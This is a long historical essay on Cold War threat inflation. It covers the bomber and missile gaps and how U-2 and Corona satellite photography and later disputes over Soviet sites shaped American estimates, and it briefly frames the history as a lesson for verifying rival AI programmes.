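# How satellite reconnaissance and treaty data exchanges corrected Cold War threat inflation, and what equivalents for AI would require

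## How an unseen rival comes to be overestimated

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that lasted from the late 1940s until the Soviet collapse in 1991. Each state built nuclear weapons, bombers and missiles, and decided how many to build partly by guessing what the other had. In the 1950s the American guesses were often too high, sometimes several times too high. From 1960 American satellites could photograph Soviet forces. In 1972 the two governments agreed by treaty not to obstruct such observation, and later treaties required each side to declare its weapons and open them to the other's inspectors. States competing in artificial intelligence (AI) today face some of the same difficulty, because much of a rival's programme is invisible from outside. This is one reason to study how the Cold War instruments worked and where they failed.

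A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the formal joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, and an agency that disagrees can record its dissent. A Special NIE covers a narrower question. A heavy bomber of the 1950s could, at least in theory, fly from Soviet territory to the United States and back, while a medium bomber could make the trip only one way. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can reach the United States from the USSR, and a medium-range one (MRBM) can reach Europe. Both are fired from a launcher, which can be a pad, a silo or a vehicle. Analysts can count launchers in satellite photographs, but not missiles stored in sheds.

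Race pressure is a state's incentive to build more weapons, or build them faster, because of what it believes a rival has or will soon have. Bombers take years to design and produce, so a government can't wait for the enemy fleet to appear and must buy based on a forecast. A wrong forecast creates the same pressure as a right one, and may even help make itself true if the rival builds in response. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the historian Garthoff observes that American analysts hardly ever allowed for the possibility that Soviet programmes were partly a response to American ones.

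### What counts as inflation

Political scientists mostly use "threat inflation" for something deliberate. Thrall and Cramer, who edited a volume on the subject, define it as an attempt by elites to stir up more alarm about a threat than "disinterested analysis would justify". *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann 2004) seeks to explain how the Iraq War was sold. The Soviet estimates of the 1950s need a wider definition, since many of the people who believed the high numbers had no agenda to promote. Here, threat inflation means presenting or believing a rival's capability or intent to be greater than the evidence supports, whether by honest error or for advantage. An estimate that fits the evidence but later turns out wrong does not count.

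Honest error and self-interest can produce the same overestimate of a rival, but they need different remedies. A Cato Institute essay summarises one school of thought, in which the problem is misperception and the remedy is to see more clearly. If someone benefits from the overestimate, a photograph helps only when the people who see it can overrule that person.

A worst-case estimate is a different thing again. An analyst who sets a figure at the upper end of what the evidence allows, so as not to be caught short, and who labels it that way, has inflated nothing. But labels come off. In an NIE of March 1956, which the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* reprints, the agencies described a future Soviet bomber force that the USSR could acquire and probably would, and then admitted that they could not say with confidence that it would have that force. A page later, in the conclusions, the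 warning had shrunk to the words "we estimate", with a flat forecast behind them of some 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in service by the middle of 1959. (Bison and Bear were NATO's names for the two Soviet heavy bombers.)

Alarm about a rival is sometimes justified, as it was about Soviet weapons science in the late 1940s and early 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, nearly three years before American experts expected one, and a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, nine months after the first American test.

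An estimate may cover a force's capability, which is what it can do, or its leaders' intentions for using it. According to Garthoff, the agencies spent nearly all their effort estimating capability, and their judgements about intention were more often assumptions than findings. It also matters whether an estimate describes present strength or forecasts future strength, because an analyst can be roughly right about how many bombers are on the airfields today and wildly wrong about how many will be there in three years.

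### From factory floor to forecast

The analysts had little direct evidence. In August 1953 a CIA official, Philip Strong, told an Air Force panel that the best intelligence on the Soviet interior was German air force photography from the Second World War. The photographs extended only as far as the Urals, according to the CIA's (1992) history of the U-2 reconnaissance aircraft. Military attachés saw parades and occasionally an aircraft on a runway. The agencies therefore had to estimate much of the bomber force indirectly, starting with the factories.

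The agencies reasoned roughly as follows. They identified the plants that could assemble large aircraft and estimated their floor space, which limited how many airframes the plants could hold. They estimated how many aircraft left the plants each month and how fast that rate would climb. They then multiplied by the months remaining and subtracted the aircraft that would never reach operational units. In March 1956 they expected Soviet plants to build about 700 Bisons and 460 Bears by mid-1959, and from those totals they derived the forecast of 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in service.

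Floor space is a misleading guide to production because it measures what a plant could build. By 1958 analysts had noticed new high-bay buildings at Soviet bomber plants, with 20 to 30 percent more floor space at some of them, but they thought much of it was meant for transport aircraft. Estimates of the production rate also tend to be too high. Observed deliveries are a minimum, so analysts add an allowance for those they didn't see. They then have to judge whether the plant will ever reach its best possible pace, and it is easy to assume that it will.

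Analysts cannot tell from either figure how long Moscow will want to keep the line running, so they have to make an assumption about intent. The agencies did this openly in the 1956 estimate. Because the evidence was "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary", they wrote, they also relied on judgements of how Soviet leaders might assess their own future requirements. They judged that those leaders would think it mandatory to be able to strike American nuclear forces, would have to rely mainly on aircraft to do it, and would therefore build many long-range bombers. This is how an American planner would have reasoned in Moscow's place. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) calls this habit mirror-imaging, because analysts presumed that the Soviet Union would follow the American lead and field a sizeable intercontinental fleet even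 though it had little experience of long-range bombing.

The errors then multiply. If capacity, rate and duration are each estimated 50% too high, the forecast is more than three times the true figure, though no single assumption looks outrageous. People also had little reason to lower the numbers. Garthoff describes the prevailing logic as insurance, because an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean paying too large a premium.

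Some of the people who estimated Soviet strength had an interest in high estimates. For most of the 1950s each armed service had primary responsibility for intelligence in its own field, so the Air Force, which wanted more bombers, also projected the size of the Soviet bomber fleet, and the CIA at first accepted its projections. In January 1948, years before anyone had seen the Soviet Bison bomber, a presidential commission had already asked for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). Contractors also sell more aircraft when the threat looks larger, and Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, list corporate goals among those that overshadowed the later work on Soviet missiles. None of this proves bad faith, since a service that expects to fight enemy bombers has honest reasons to fear them. The Army, which argued for lower numbers, had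 its own interest, because it competed with the Air Force for money.

The rival may also encourage overestimates. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957) describes what Moscow could gain from misleading the United States. If Washington underestimated Soviet strength, it might cut its forces and be outmatched in a crisis, while if it overestimated that strength, it might strain the American economy to keep up or accept unnecessary setbacks. The gains from being overestimated give a weak state a motive to look strong. According to the paper, a hoax's success also depends a good deal on what the victim is already inclined to believe.

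### The bomber gap

An American attaché first saw the Bison, a Soviet jet bomber, at an airfield south of Moscow in 1953. It was not based on Western designs, and it seemed to match the American B-52, which was only then going into production. At first, intelligence agencies still made a modest forecast, projecting in 1954 that the Soviets would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959.

By the CIA's later account, ten Bisons, probably every one in existence, flew around the reviewing stand in different formations at the 1955 Moscow air display, and observers counted at least 20. Analysts assumed that some of the fleet had been unable to fly that day, so they applied the usual serviceability rates and inferred that there might be 40. This was four times the probable total, even before anyone estimated a production rate. Three Bears also appeared that July, and the agencies concluded that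 a large build-up had begun. (In Arms Control Wonk's account, ten Bears and Bisons made six passes in July.)

The forecasts jumped to 700 heavy bombers by mid-1959 and then, in a special estimate of January 1957, to 800 by mid-1960. Yet the agencies gave the same figures for aircraft in service in January and October 1956, 40 Bisons and 35 Bears. They cited the rapid growth in the number of Soviet bomber regiments as support for the new estimate, but in their own tables all the growth was in Badgers, a medium bomber. The document (CIA, 1957) again included the warning about fragmentary evidence.

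In a dissenting footnote, the Army's intelligence chief wrote that Soviet plants would have to deliver more than ten Bison bombers a month to get from 40 to 500 by mid-1960. The evidence showed two or three a month, a rate that had been roughly constant for some time. Reaching ten would mean converting factories that were making other aircraft and running all of them at or near their best. At three a month, 45 months of production would add 135 Bisons to the 40 already in service. The Army accordingly proposed a range of 180 to 500, keeping the high figure as the upper limit even in its dissent.

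By then the CIA's U-2 had already made five flights over Soviet territory, in July 1956. It could take photographs from above 69,000 feet, out of reach of Soviet fighters. The Air Force had claimed that the USSR had almost 100 Bisons, but those flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. Because of those pictures, the White House refused Air Force requests for extra B-52s to "catch up". This is one of the period's most direct examples of observation reducing the pressure to race.

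The CIA's U-2 history overstates the case when it says that the photographs ended the controversy. They covered only nine of the roughly 25 bases that the agencies believed were in use, which was enough to refute the Air Force's claim but not to establish a total. More important, the forecast depended on what the Soviet government planned for 1960, which a photograph of an empty runway in 1956 could not show. Secrecy also slowed the correction, because many analysts were not cleared to see the U-2 material. When the CIA began to issue lower Bison production figures in November 1956 without naming their source, some members of Congress suspected that either the old figures had served to support Air Force budgets or the White House had ordered the new ones to hold down spending.

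The forecasts were corrected over the next year and a half. The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), written that May, put 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears in service, where an earlier estimate had projected 90 and 130 by the middle of the year. The agency's estimators agreed that this cast doubt on the forecast of 800, but they advised waiting for the next annual estimate rather than publishing a separate correction. After the 1958 estimate, the president's son, John Eisenhower, compared the two latest annual papers for the White House in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* and found that the bomber forecasts had fallen steeply. He noted that the agencies had disagreed over the 1957 figures. The Army and the Joint Staff thought them too high, the Navy favoured the low end, and the Air Force maintained that they covered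 only bombers, not tankers.

| Estimate | Heavy bombers in service that year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | about 75 | 700 by mid-1959 |
| January 1957 | about 75 (October 1956) | 800 by mid-1960 |
| Annual estimate, 1957 (with tankers) | 90–150 | 400–600 by 1960 |
| Special estimate, 1958 (forecast with tankers) | 100–125 | 100–200 by mid-1960 |

By the spring of 1958, analysts believed that Bison production had nearly stopped at about 85 aircraft, all from a single factory. Soviet plants built fewer than 100 in total. Garthoff puts the final heavy bomber force, including other types, at no more than 150, plus 50 aircraft equipped as tankers. Forecasts had been for 700 to 800. The Soviet leaders seem never to have been satisfied with the Bison, and by the late 1950s they had decided to concentrate on ICBMs. American fears soon shifted from the bomber gap to a "missile gap".

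### Errors in the other direction

Ignorance of a rival can lead to underestimates as well as overestimates. Overestimates are easier to remember, particularly when they cause a public outcry, which is partly why the bomber gap is famous. Garthoff's list of the lesser errors of the 1950s contains almost as many underestimates as overestimates. American agencies overestimated the Soviet submarine fleet, an aircraft carrier force, all-weather fighters, military manpower late in the decade and the early stockpile of nuclear weapons. They underestimated Soviet military spending, manpower early in the decade, uranium production and the medium bomber force. In the 1960s, their forecasts of Soviet missiles were too low.

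The estimates of Soviet medium bombers suggest that method alone does not explain the overestimates. In March 1956 the agencies forecast 700 Badgers by mid-1959, but by April 1958 they already counted about 900. The same analysts, using the same limited evidence, guessed too low on the aircraft best suited to targets in Europe and Asia and several times too high on those that could reach the United States and return. Garthoff judges that none of the lesser errors had much influence on national policy. The errors that did were overestimates of the bombers and missiles that could hit American cities.

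## How Corona photographs cut the estimate of Soviet missiles

The missile gap was a belief, common in Washington from 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union was deploying ICBMs sooner and in greater numbers than the United States. It grew out of two Soviet achievements in 1957, a successful ICBM test announced in August and the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Later that year, American agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 if it hurried. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, argues that no solid evidence supported this number. In his account, analysts had earlier calculated that Moscow would want about 500 bombers to hit its American targets, and when the bombers did not appear, they applied the same number to missiles.

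The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimate. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim.

### Missiles without launch sites

The agencies approved the next important estimate, NIE 11-8-59, in February 1960. They now forecast the number of missiles on launchers rather than the number built, and expected 140 to 200 by mid-1961. They still based the forecast on assumed factory output, as they had for bombers. The low figure assumed one factory was producing missiles, and the high figure assumed two.

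The intelligence agencies did lower their expectations in one respect, because the Soviet Union had tested fewer ICBMs than predicted. American radars and listening posts could follow Soviet test flights, and in November 1958 a panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, it had seen only 15. It concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace rather than as a crash effort, and the agencies, including the Air Force, agreed. But the Air Force's intelligence chief thought Moscow wanted decisive superiority and would keep building until it achieved it. He forecast 640 launchers for mid-1963, while the other agencies forecast 350 to 450.

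Nobody had yet found a launch site outside the test ranges. Early in 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected sites, many of them from a list that the Air Force had kept largely to itself. An analyst at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, recalls in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that by April the group had concluded that the Tyuratam test range in Kazakhstan was the only operational ICBM site. That conclusion came four months before the first satellite photograph and was very nearly right. But a CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird reprint, describes the finding more cautiously. The group had one confirmed site, four possible ones, twelve it could not decide about, and the rest doubtful or negative. It had not found a second site, but it could not rule one out, because no American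 camera had covered most of the country.

Some CIA analysts still found the silence suspicious. Roland Inlow, who ran the agency's missile branch, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and he saw no trace of them. On 1 May 1960 the agency sent a U-2 to photograph several suspected sites, including Plesetsk and Yur'ya in northern Russia. Soviet air defences shot it down near Sverdlovsk. The Soviets captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, and U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended.

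Without new photographs, the agencies could no longer agree even on a range for the number of Soviet ICBMs. NIE 11-8-60, of August 1960, had 36 dissenting footnotes and three competing projections of the Soviet missile programme. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Army and Navy expected the Soviet Union to have 50 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961, while the CIA expected 150 and the Air Force 200.

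### How Corona worked

Corona was the first American photographic satellite, a joint programme of the CIA and the Air Force that flew until 1972. For its first few years, its cover story was a series of scientific flights called Discoverer. Much of Kenneth Greer's internal history of the programme, which the CIA (1995) later declassified, describes failures. Rockets misfired, satellites tumbled, cameras jammed, and capsules came down in the wrong ocean or sank.

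The Corona satellite sent its film back to earth rather than transmitting the pictures. On 18 August 1960 a rocket put the first successful camera into orbit with 20 pounds of film. As the satellite crossed the Soviet Union, its lens swept at right angles to the line of flight and photographed the ground in successive strips. The ground passed below at about five miles a second, so the camera had to shift the image to match or every frame would blur. It also had to time its exposures to the satellite's height and speed, or there would be gaps between the strips.

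The exposed film wound into a capsule in the nose. On the seventeenth orbit the capsule separated, a small rocket slowed it so that it fell, and a parachute opened at 60,000 feet. A transport aircraft hooked it out of the air near Hawaii at about 8,500 feet, on the third attempt. Later capsules could float for a time if the aircraft missed them, while ships looked for them. A plug of compressed salt then dissolved and let them sink, so that nobody else could recover them.

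That one flight photographed more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights together. Interpreters found 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites in the film. But the pictures were much coarser than the U-2's. The first Corona camera had a ground resolution of about 40 feet, which is roughly the size of the smallest object a viewer could make out. An interpreter could pick out a rail spur, a large building or a new clearing in a forest, but little else. When analysts used film from 1960 and 1961 to study a uranium plant in Romania, they could confirm its general layout but could not measure any heights.

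Coverage was also patchy. By August 1961 the programme had attempted 17 flights with cameras and recovered usable film from four, which covered nearly half of the area the agencies wanted to see. Cloud hid some of the ground under the satellite's track, and photographing a site again required another successful flight.

### Learning to recognise a launch site

An early Corona flight, in December 1960, photographed a large installation at Plesetsk, but the picture was not clear enough to prove that it had launchers. When the agencies wrote NIE 11-8-61 in June 1961, they could not positively identify any ICBM launcher away from the test range, but still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100.

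The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) explains how the agencies reached an estimate of 50 launchers, which they thought would mean 10 to 15 sites. Production was no obstacle, because one large factory, building up to 10 or 15 missiles a month, could have supplied 125 to 200 for operational use by mid-1961. Launch sites took 18 to 24 months to build, and fair evidence about Plesetsk and one other place suggested that at least two to four were probably under construction before 1960. To get from those few sites to 50 launchers, the analysts relied mainly on their "sense of the tempo" of the programme and their judgement of how much their coverage had probably missed. They admitted that they could not tell whether they had found so little because their search was poor or because there was little to find.

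To learn what a missile site looked like, analysts studied Tyuratam, where they knew there was one. Tyuratam had three launch areas. Areas A and B each had a huge pad over a pit, and trains brought the missile to the pad. Area C, which Soviet builders began in the second half of 1959, was much simpler. It had two pads and no pits, and lorries would bring the missile from a nearby checkout building. A U-2 had photographed it half-built. Analysts guessed that Area C was the model for sites in the field, and that those sites would lie near railways, since only trains could carry missiles that large over long distances.

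Interpreters studying film from flights in June and July 1961 found paired launch pads at Yur'ya and Yoshkar-Ola, north-east of Moscow, and at Verkhnyaya Salda in the Urals. The pads were served by road and closely resembled those of Area C. Near Kostroma, the interpreters found a clearing of the right shape that might become a fourth complex. Yur'ya was the furthest along, with eight launchers in four pairs. The complexes were in dense woodland, which hid them from people on the ground but not from a camera overhead.

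Analysts had already suspected Yur'ya and Verkhnyaya Salda, but not Yoshkar-Ola or Kostroma. The last two finds may have been the most useful, because they showed that interpreters could spot a site without a tip. Once analysts trusted their ability to recognise a site, they could treat a clear photograph without one as evidence that none was there. Many of the suspected places were now plainly empty, and the agencies wrote that undiscovered complexes were extremely unlikely wherever they had good film. By 1968 they could state flatly that the Soviet Union had started no new ICBM complexes in the past year.

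### The estimate of 21 September 1961

In early September 1961 the CIA's acting director, General Charles Cabell, warned President Kennedy in *Current Status of Soviet and Satellite Military Forces* that the figure of 50 to 100 was "probably too high". On 21 September the agencies formally lowered their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, in NIE 11-8/1-61, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961, State Department edition).

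| Estimate | ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-8-59 (February 1960) | 140–200; Air Force 185 | 350–450; Air Force 640 |
| NIE 11-8-60 (August 1960) | Army and Navy 50; CIA 150; Air Force 200 | Army and Navy 200; CIA 400; Air Force 700 |
| NIE 11-8-61 (June 1961) | 50–100; Army and Navy "a few"; State Department 75–125; Air Force at least 120 | 150–300; Army and Navy 100–200; State Department 200–450; Air Force 550 |
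| NIE 11-8/1-61 (21 September 1961) | 10–25 (as of September); Air Force about 50 | 75–125; Air Force about 250 |
| Later American count | 4 | 91 |

The last row comes from Parkinson and Potter, who took it from the CIA's analysis of the whole Soviet programme later in the 1960s. It is an American reconstruction, not a Soviet record, but it agrees with the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), in which the agencies concluded that Moscow had deployed its first ICBM, the SS-6, at only four launchers on one complex. *Soviet Missile and Space Programs in the President's Daily Brief* (David, 2016) gives the number of American ICBMs deployed in September 1961 as 63, so the missile gap favoured the United States.

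The February 1960 forecast was 35 to 50 times the actual number of launchers, which was four, and even the corrected September estimate was two and a half to six times that number. This comparison slightly overstates the September error, because the low end of that estimate included launchers at the Tyuratam test range that could have been fired in a war. But the high end allowed for possible complexes where nobody had looked, and there were none.

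The Army and Navy had come closest, in a footnote to the June estimate that correctly put the number at "a few" before the decisive photographs were taken. But every service's budget was at stake, so a reader of the estimate had no good way of knowing which service to believe. The photographs gave the other agencies a reason to move towards the Army and Navy's number.

In September 1961 Corona had not yet confirmed the four launchers that existed. They were at Plesetsk, and the film was still too poor to show whether Plesetsk had launchers at all. The Navy thought on balance that it did not. Firm identification came from a satellite flight in 1962. The three complexes that interpreters had identified with certainty were all unfinished building sites. (David describes the complexes found by then as four operational ones, which does not fit the estimate.)

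The photographs that removed most of an imagined missile threat to American cities also confirmed a very large threat to European ones, which people who tell the story as the end of a scare tend to leave out. In the same document, the agencies confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 operational launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. They had given much the same number in June and now held it with more confidence. Interpreters had firmly identified about 50 sites with some 200 pads in a belt from the Baltic to southern Ukraine. Because these sites came in pairs, they could infer about ten more where scattered cloud hid one of the two. The agencies had previously thought that medium-range units moved about, but they now learned that most if not all of them used fixed sites.

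### The Air Force dissent

The Air Force did not accept the new ICBM figure. Its intelligence chief estimated that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 100 by mid-1962 and 250 by mid-1963. He argued that the SS-6 had been available early and had performed well in tests, so the Soviets must have deployed it in substantial numbers and would keep deploying it until its successor was ready.

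Gaps in the satellite coverage left some room for the Air Force's dissent, though its budget interests may also have played a part. The agencies claimed good coverage of only somewhat more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. If 50 launchers had stood in six complexes of about eight each, placed at random, and the satellite had seen half the territory clearly, the chance that all six complexes would fall in the unseen half is one in 64. That calculation suggests the Air Force was probably wrong, but missile sites are not placed at random. Corona had covered parts of the north-west badly, and the one real complex was in that region. The earliest version of the SS-6 would have been based there because its shorter range still reached much of the United States. An honest analyst could therefore have given some probability to a few more complexes.

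The size of the Air Force's reduced estimate is harder to defend. Nobody had found a missile complex in the unseen territory, and the argument from the missile's good performance relied on assumptions about what Moscow would sensibly have done. The same kind of reasoning had already failed with the bombers. Still, the Air Force had claimed at least 120 launchers in June and cut that figure by more than half within about three months, a larger concession than its reputation in this affair would suggest.

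### Penkovsky and the other sources

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. According to a CIA report of 16 May, he said that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a large ICBM force that hardly existed. Penkovsky also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have such a force, because its whole economy was working towards it.

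Penkovsky was right on both counts, and some accounts give him a good share of the credit for closing the gap. The dates suggest that he had little effect on the numbers. In briefing notes from 8 May, eight days before that report, the CIA had already lowered its estimate from 150 launchers to between 50 and 100, and had noted that a strict reading of the evidence could lead to fewer than 50. A month later, with the report in hand, the agencies gave the same range of 50 to 100. What seems to be his information appears in a footnote to the June estimate, in which senior Soviet officers dismiss the talk of hundreds of ICBMs as idle. Word from the April meetings may have reached the analysts sooner, though nothing in the notes suggests this. The estimate fell to 10 to 25 only after the film of June and July.

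The analysts had reason to be cautious. Penkovsky was one man repeating what generals had told him, and a government that spread false stories of its strength might also plant a plausible story of its weakness. Parkinson and Potter judge that his word alone could not have ended belief in the missile gap, and that it tentatively supported an idea most analysts still considered close to heresy. His report did weaken the analysts' confidence. Inlow's reaction was that, after three years of urgent collection, the evidence for Soviet deployment "really hadn't been much".

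Spies and listening posts were more useful for explaining the photographs. A picture of eight pads at Yur'ya could not show whether missiles could be fired from them. But the agencies had tracked 39 launch attempts at Tyuratam between January and mid-September 1961. Of these, 26 involved new types of rocket, and about half of those 26 failed. The agencies also knew from the layout of Area C that the new pads suited a smaller missile than the SS-6, and a clandestine source had reported that the Soviet leadership wanted a less bulky ICBM. Together these facts meant that the pads at Yur'ya were meant for a missile still being tested, which would probably not be ready before the second half of 1962. Analysts could therefore count them as future launchers and leave them out of the present total.

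The same evidence explained why the force was so small. The SS-6 was reliable, but it was enormous and could not stay fueled for long. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few and work on a successor instead. American analysts had seen the SS-6 perform well in repeated tests, so they had assumed the Soviets would deploy it in large numbers.

### The forecast for 1963

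The September estimate also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, so the new method can be tested against later events. The agencies now counted complexes under construction instead of starting from factory output. They allowed for some complexes they had not found and used the building time they had worked out from Yur'ya.

The high figure of about 120 launchers was based on the assumption that eight complexes were under way, that four more would be started by the end of the year, and that all twelve would be ready within about 18 months. With eight launchers each, they would add 96 launchers to the 25 that might already exist. The low figure of 74 was based on six complexes under way, two more to come, and 10 existing launchers.

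In October 1963, three or four months after the mid-1963 date of the forecast, the agencies judged that 105 to 120 ICBM launchers were operational, not counting about 15 at Tyuratam. The later count for mid-1963 is 91. Both counts fall within the forecast range. The Air Force's figure of 250 was more than double either count, and the 1960 forecasts, which ran from 200 to 700, were all far too high.

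Some of this accuracy was luck. By 1963 interpreters had found 18 complexes, all of which Soviet builders had begun before December 1961. The forecast had allowed for a dozen new ones at most. The agencies had missed much of what was already under construction, and their total was right because the Soviet programme then stalled for several months in 1962, apparently over technical problems with both new missiles. The starting figure of 10 to 25 was also too high. But errors in a count of building sites are limited by the number of sites and the time it takes to finish them. The Air Force's forecast had no such limit because it depended on Moscow continuing to deploy the SS-6, which it stopped doing after four.

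## What satellite photographs could not settle

By 1970 American satellites could routinely distinguish objects about 45 centimetres across. But in *Breakout Warning*, a secret study of treaty verification for the US government, Perry (1977) noted that "enigmas", installations analysts could see but not explain, had multiplied since 1970. He thought better cameras might be exposing more of them, but he also suspected that Americans were losing their intuitive understanding of what Soviet engineers were trying to do.

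Interpreters recognised the Yur'ya launch pads in 1961 because they resembled known ones at Tyuratam. Without such an example for comparison, interpreters could fail to understand even a clear photograph. American satellites photographed a set of underground grain stores for several years, including during their construction, but nobody understood what they were until Soviet emigrants explained.

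### What a site is for

In the early 1960s satellites photographed a new missile complex under construction near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia. The CIA (1964) had photo-interpreters compare it with the Soviet antimissile test centre at Sary Shagan, and they labelled it either an antimissile or an air-defence site. An air-defence missile shoots at aircraft, while an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) shoots at far faster incoming warheads. The two can look much alike from overhead because the differences lie in the missile's own warhead, the computers that aim it, and any link to distant radars that could provide warning in time. The answer mattered in Washington because one argument for putting several warheads on each American missile was that they could overwhelm a Soviet missile defence.

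The agencies split three ways over the sites' purpose in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1965). Most thought the sites were probably for long-range air defence. The intelligence chiefs of the Army, the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought missile defence more likely. The Navy and the National Security Agency leaned towards air defence but thought it was too early to be confident.

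Two years later interpreters had found more than 40 complexes, twice as many as the year before, and most agencies had become more confident that these were for air defence. But the late-1967 estimate, also called *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, ends its discussion of missile defence with four statements of dissent or qualification. The Navy thought the sites had negligible value against missiles. The Army thought they could stop missiles wherever the Soviet Union's large early-warning radars supported them. The Air Force thought they could probably do so even without those radars.

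The DIA's director, Joseph Carroll, had changed his mind. Photographs did not show whether the sites had an ABM role, so he considered what that role would require. To defend themselves and their immediate surroundings against missiles, the sites would need nuclear warheads and suitable computers. To defend a wide area, they would also need data from the big radars and a central command network. Even then, only about 30 complexes could do it, and only against attacks from the north and north-west. After a long wait, no tangible evidence of these things had appeared, so Carroll judged an ABM role unlikely, though he would not exclude it.

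The Air Force replied that the evidence neither proved nor disproved that a command network existed. That was true, but the same could be said of almost any hidden system. The Air Force's view did have some support. The new missile performed poorly at low altitude, where American bombers had begun to practise flying, so it seemed odd to build so many sites against them. The other agencies answered that Moscow was worried about fast, high-flying aircraft and about missiles that bombers could launch from a distance.

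In *'Foretesting' ABM Systems*, Sayre Stevens of the CIA criticised an analyst who had designed an imaginary ABM system to fit a radar at Sary Shagan, had it tested mathematically to show that it would work, and then assumed that the Soviets were building it. More than one design can fit the same photographs, so the analyst's design may not be the one the Soviets were building.

By October 1968 there were about 60 complexes, according to the State Department's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1968), and the agencies still could not rule out an ABM role. David reports that they eventually concluded the missile had no such role. The ABM Treaty of 1972 partly avoided the problem by restricting something cameras could see. Perry explains that American negotiators wanted to stop either side from upgrading air-defence missiles and relied mainly on a ban on certain large radars, which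 they expected to be easy to watch from space.

The site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, led to a worse mistake. Major General George Keegan, the head of US Air Force intelligence, became convinced that Soviet scientists there were developing a charged-particle beam, a weapon that would destroy incoming warheads with particles moving at close to the speed of light. He retired in January 1977 and made his case public. In May, the trade journal *Aviation Week* reported that such a weapon might soon neutralise the entire American missile force. The site was in fact a test station for nuclear rocket engines, which use a reactor to heat hydrogen and expel it as exhaust. *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) compares the two interpretations of the site item by item.

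| What the Americans observed | Beam-weapon reading | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Building 700 feet long, with concrete walls said to be 10 feet thick | Housing for an accelerator and its power sources | Test hall for three rocket reactors |
| Steel spheres about 18 metres across, sunk in granite | Stores for energy from nuclear explosions or pulse generators | Tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Tank cars of liquid hydrogen | Supply for pumping out the beam tubes | Supply for the tanks |
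| Concentric rings of sensors | Instruments to track the beam | Radiation monitors |
| Large hydrogen flames | Energy discharged after beam tests | Rocket exhaust |

Nearly every observation in the table was sound. Analysts at first thought the sensors monitored drifting hydrogen, which was roughly correct, but some dropped the idea because the rings seemed too precisely laid out. Daniel Graham, a former DIA director and himself a hawk, objected that Keegan had stacked one worst-case assumption on another. The CIA, the DIA and President Carter all rejected Keegan's claim in 1977.

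But they did not have a better explanation. That November Perry still listed the site, which analysts called "Peanuts", among the unsolved enigmas. The United States had given up its own nuclear rocket programme and Moscow had not announced one, so nobody seems to have thought of rockets. The Soviets also timed their reactor tests for hours when no American satellite was overhead. In Pike's account, the alarm helped win money for American laser weapons between 1978 and 1980, although the government had dismissed the evidence for it. Pike, a severe critic of Keegan, concedes that the site had some connection with laser research. Outsiders learned what the site was for only when foreign visitors toured it in September 1992.

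### What a government will build next

A satellite can photograph a missile silo soon after builders break ground, which gives a year or two of warning. Forecasts further ahead depend on decisions the rival may not have made yet. American analysts overestimated Soviet ambition in the 1950s and underestimated it in the 1960s. In October 1964 the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970. The following spring, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara said publicly that he saw no sign of Moscow trying to match the American force. By late 1968, according to David, the Soviet Union had 896 ICBMs and was still digging silos, and by the end of 1973 it had 1,485.

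Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, built a general argument on such errors in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He compared the forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that defence secretaries had given Congress each year from the early 1960s with the numbers the Soviet Union later had. In 51 comparisons, the top of the forecast range reached the actual number only nine times. The middle of the range exceeded it twice, and the bottom never did. Wohlstetter concluded that the usual story of the arms race, in which Americans overestimated the Soviet Union and then overbuilt, did not fit these years.

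Wohlstetter's critics, including the political scientist Michael Nacht, thought he had chosen his evidence too narrowly. His series starts after the bomber and missile gaps, the two largest overestimates. It covers missiles and bombers but not missile defences, where some American fears had far exceeded what the Soviets deployed. And planners often bought weapons to meet a worst case rather than the published forecast, so a low forecast need not have restrained them. The last objection seems the strongest, because it means his numbers could be right and his conclusion about the arms race still wrong. The starting date matters less for judging satellites, since the series covers the years in which the United States had them. In that period American analysts counted existing silos well but still missed the scale of the Soviet build-up.

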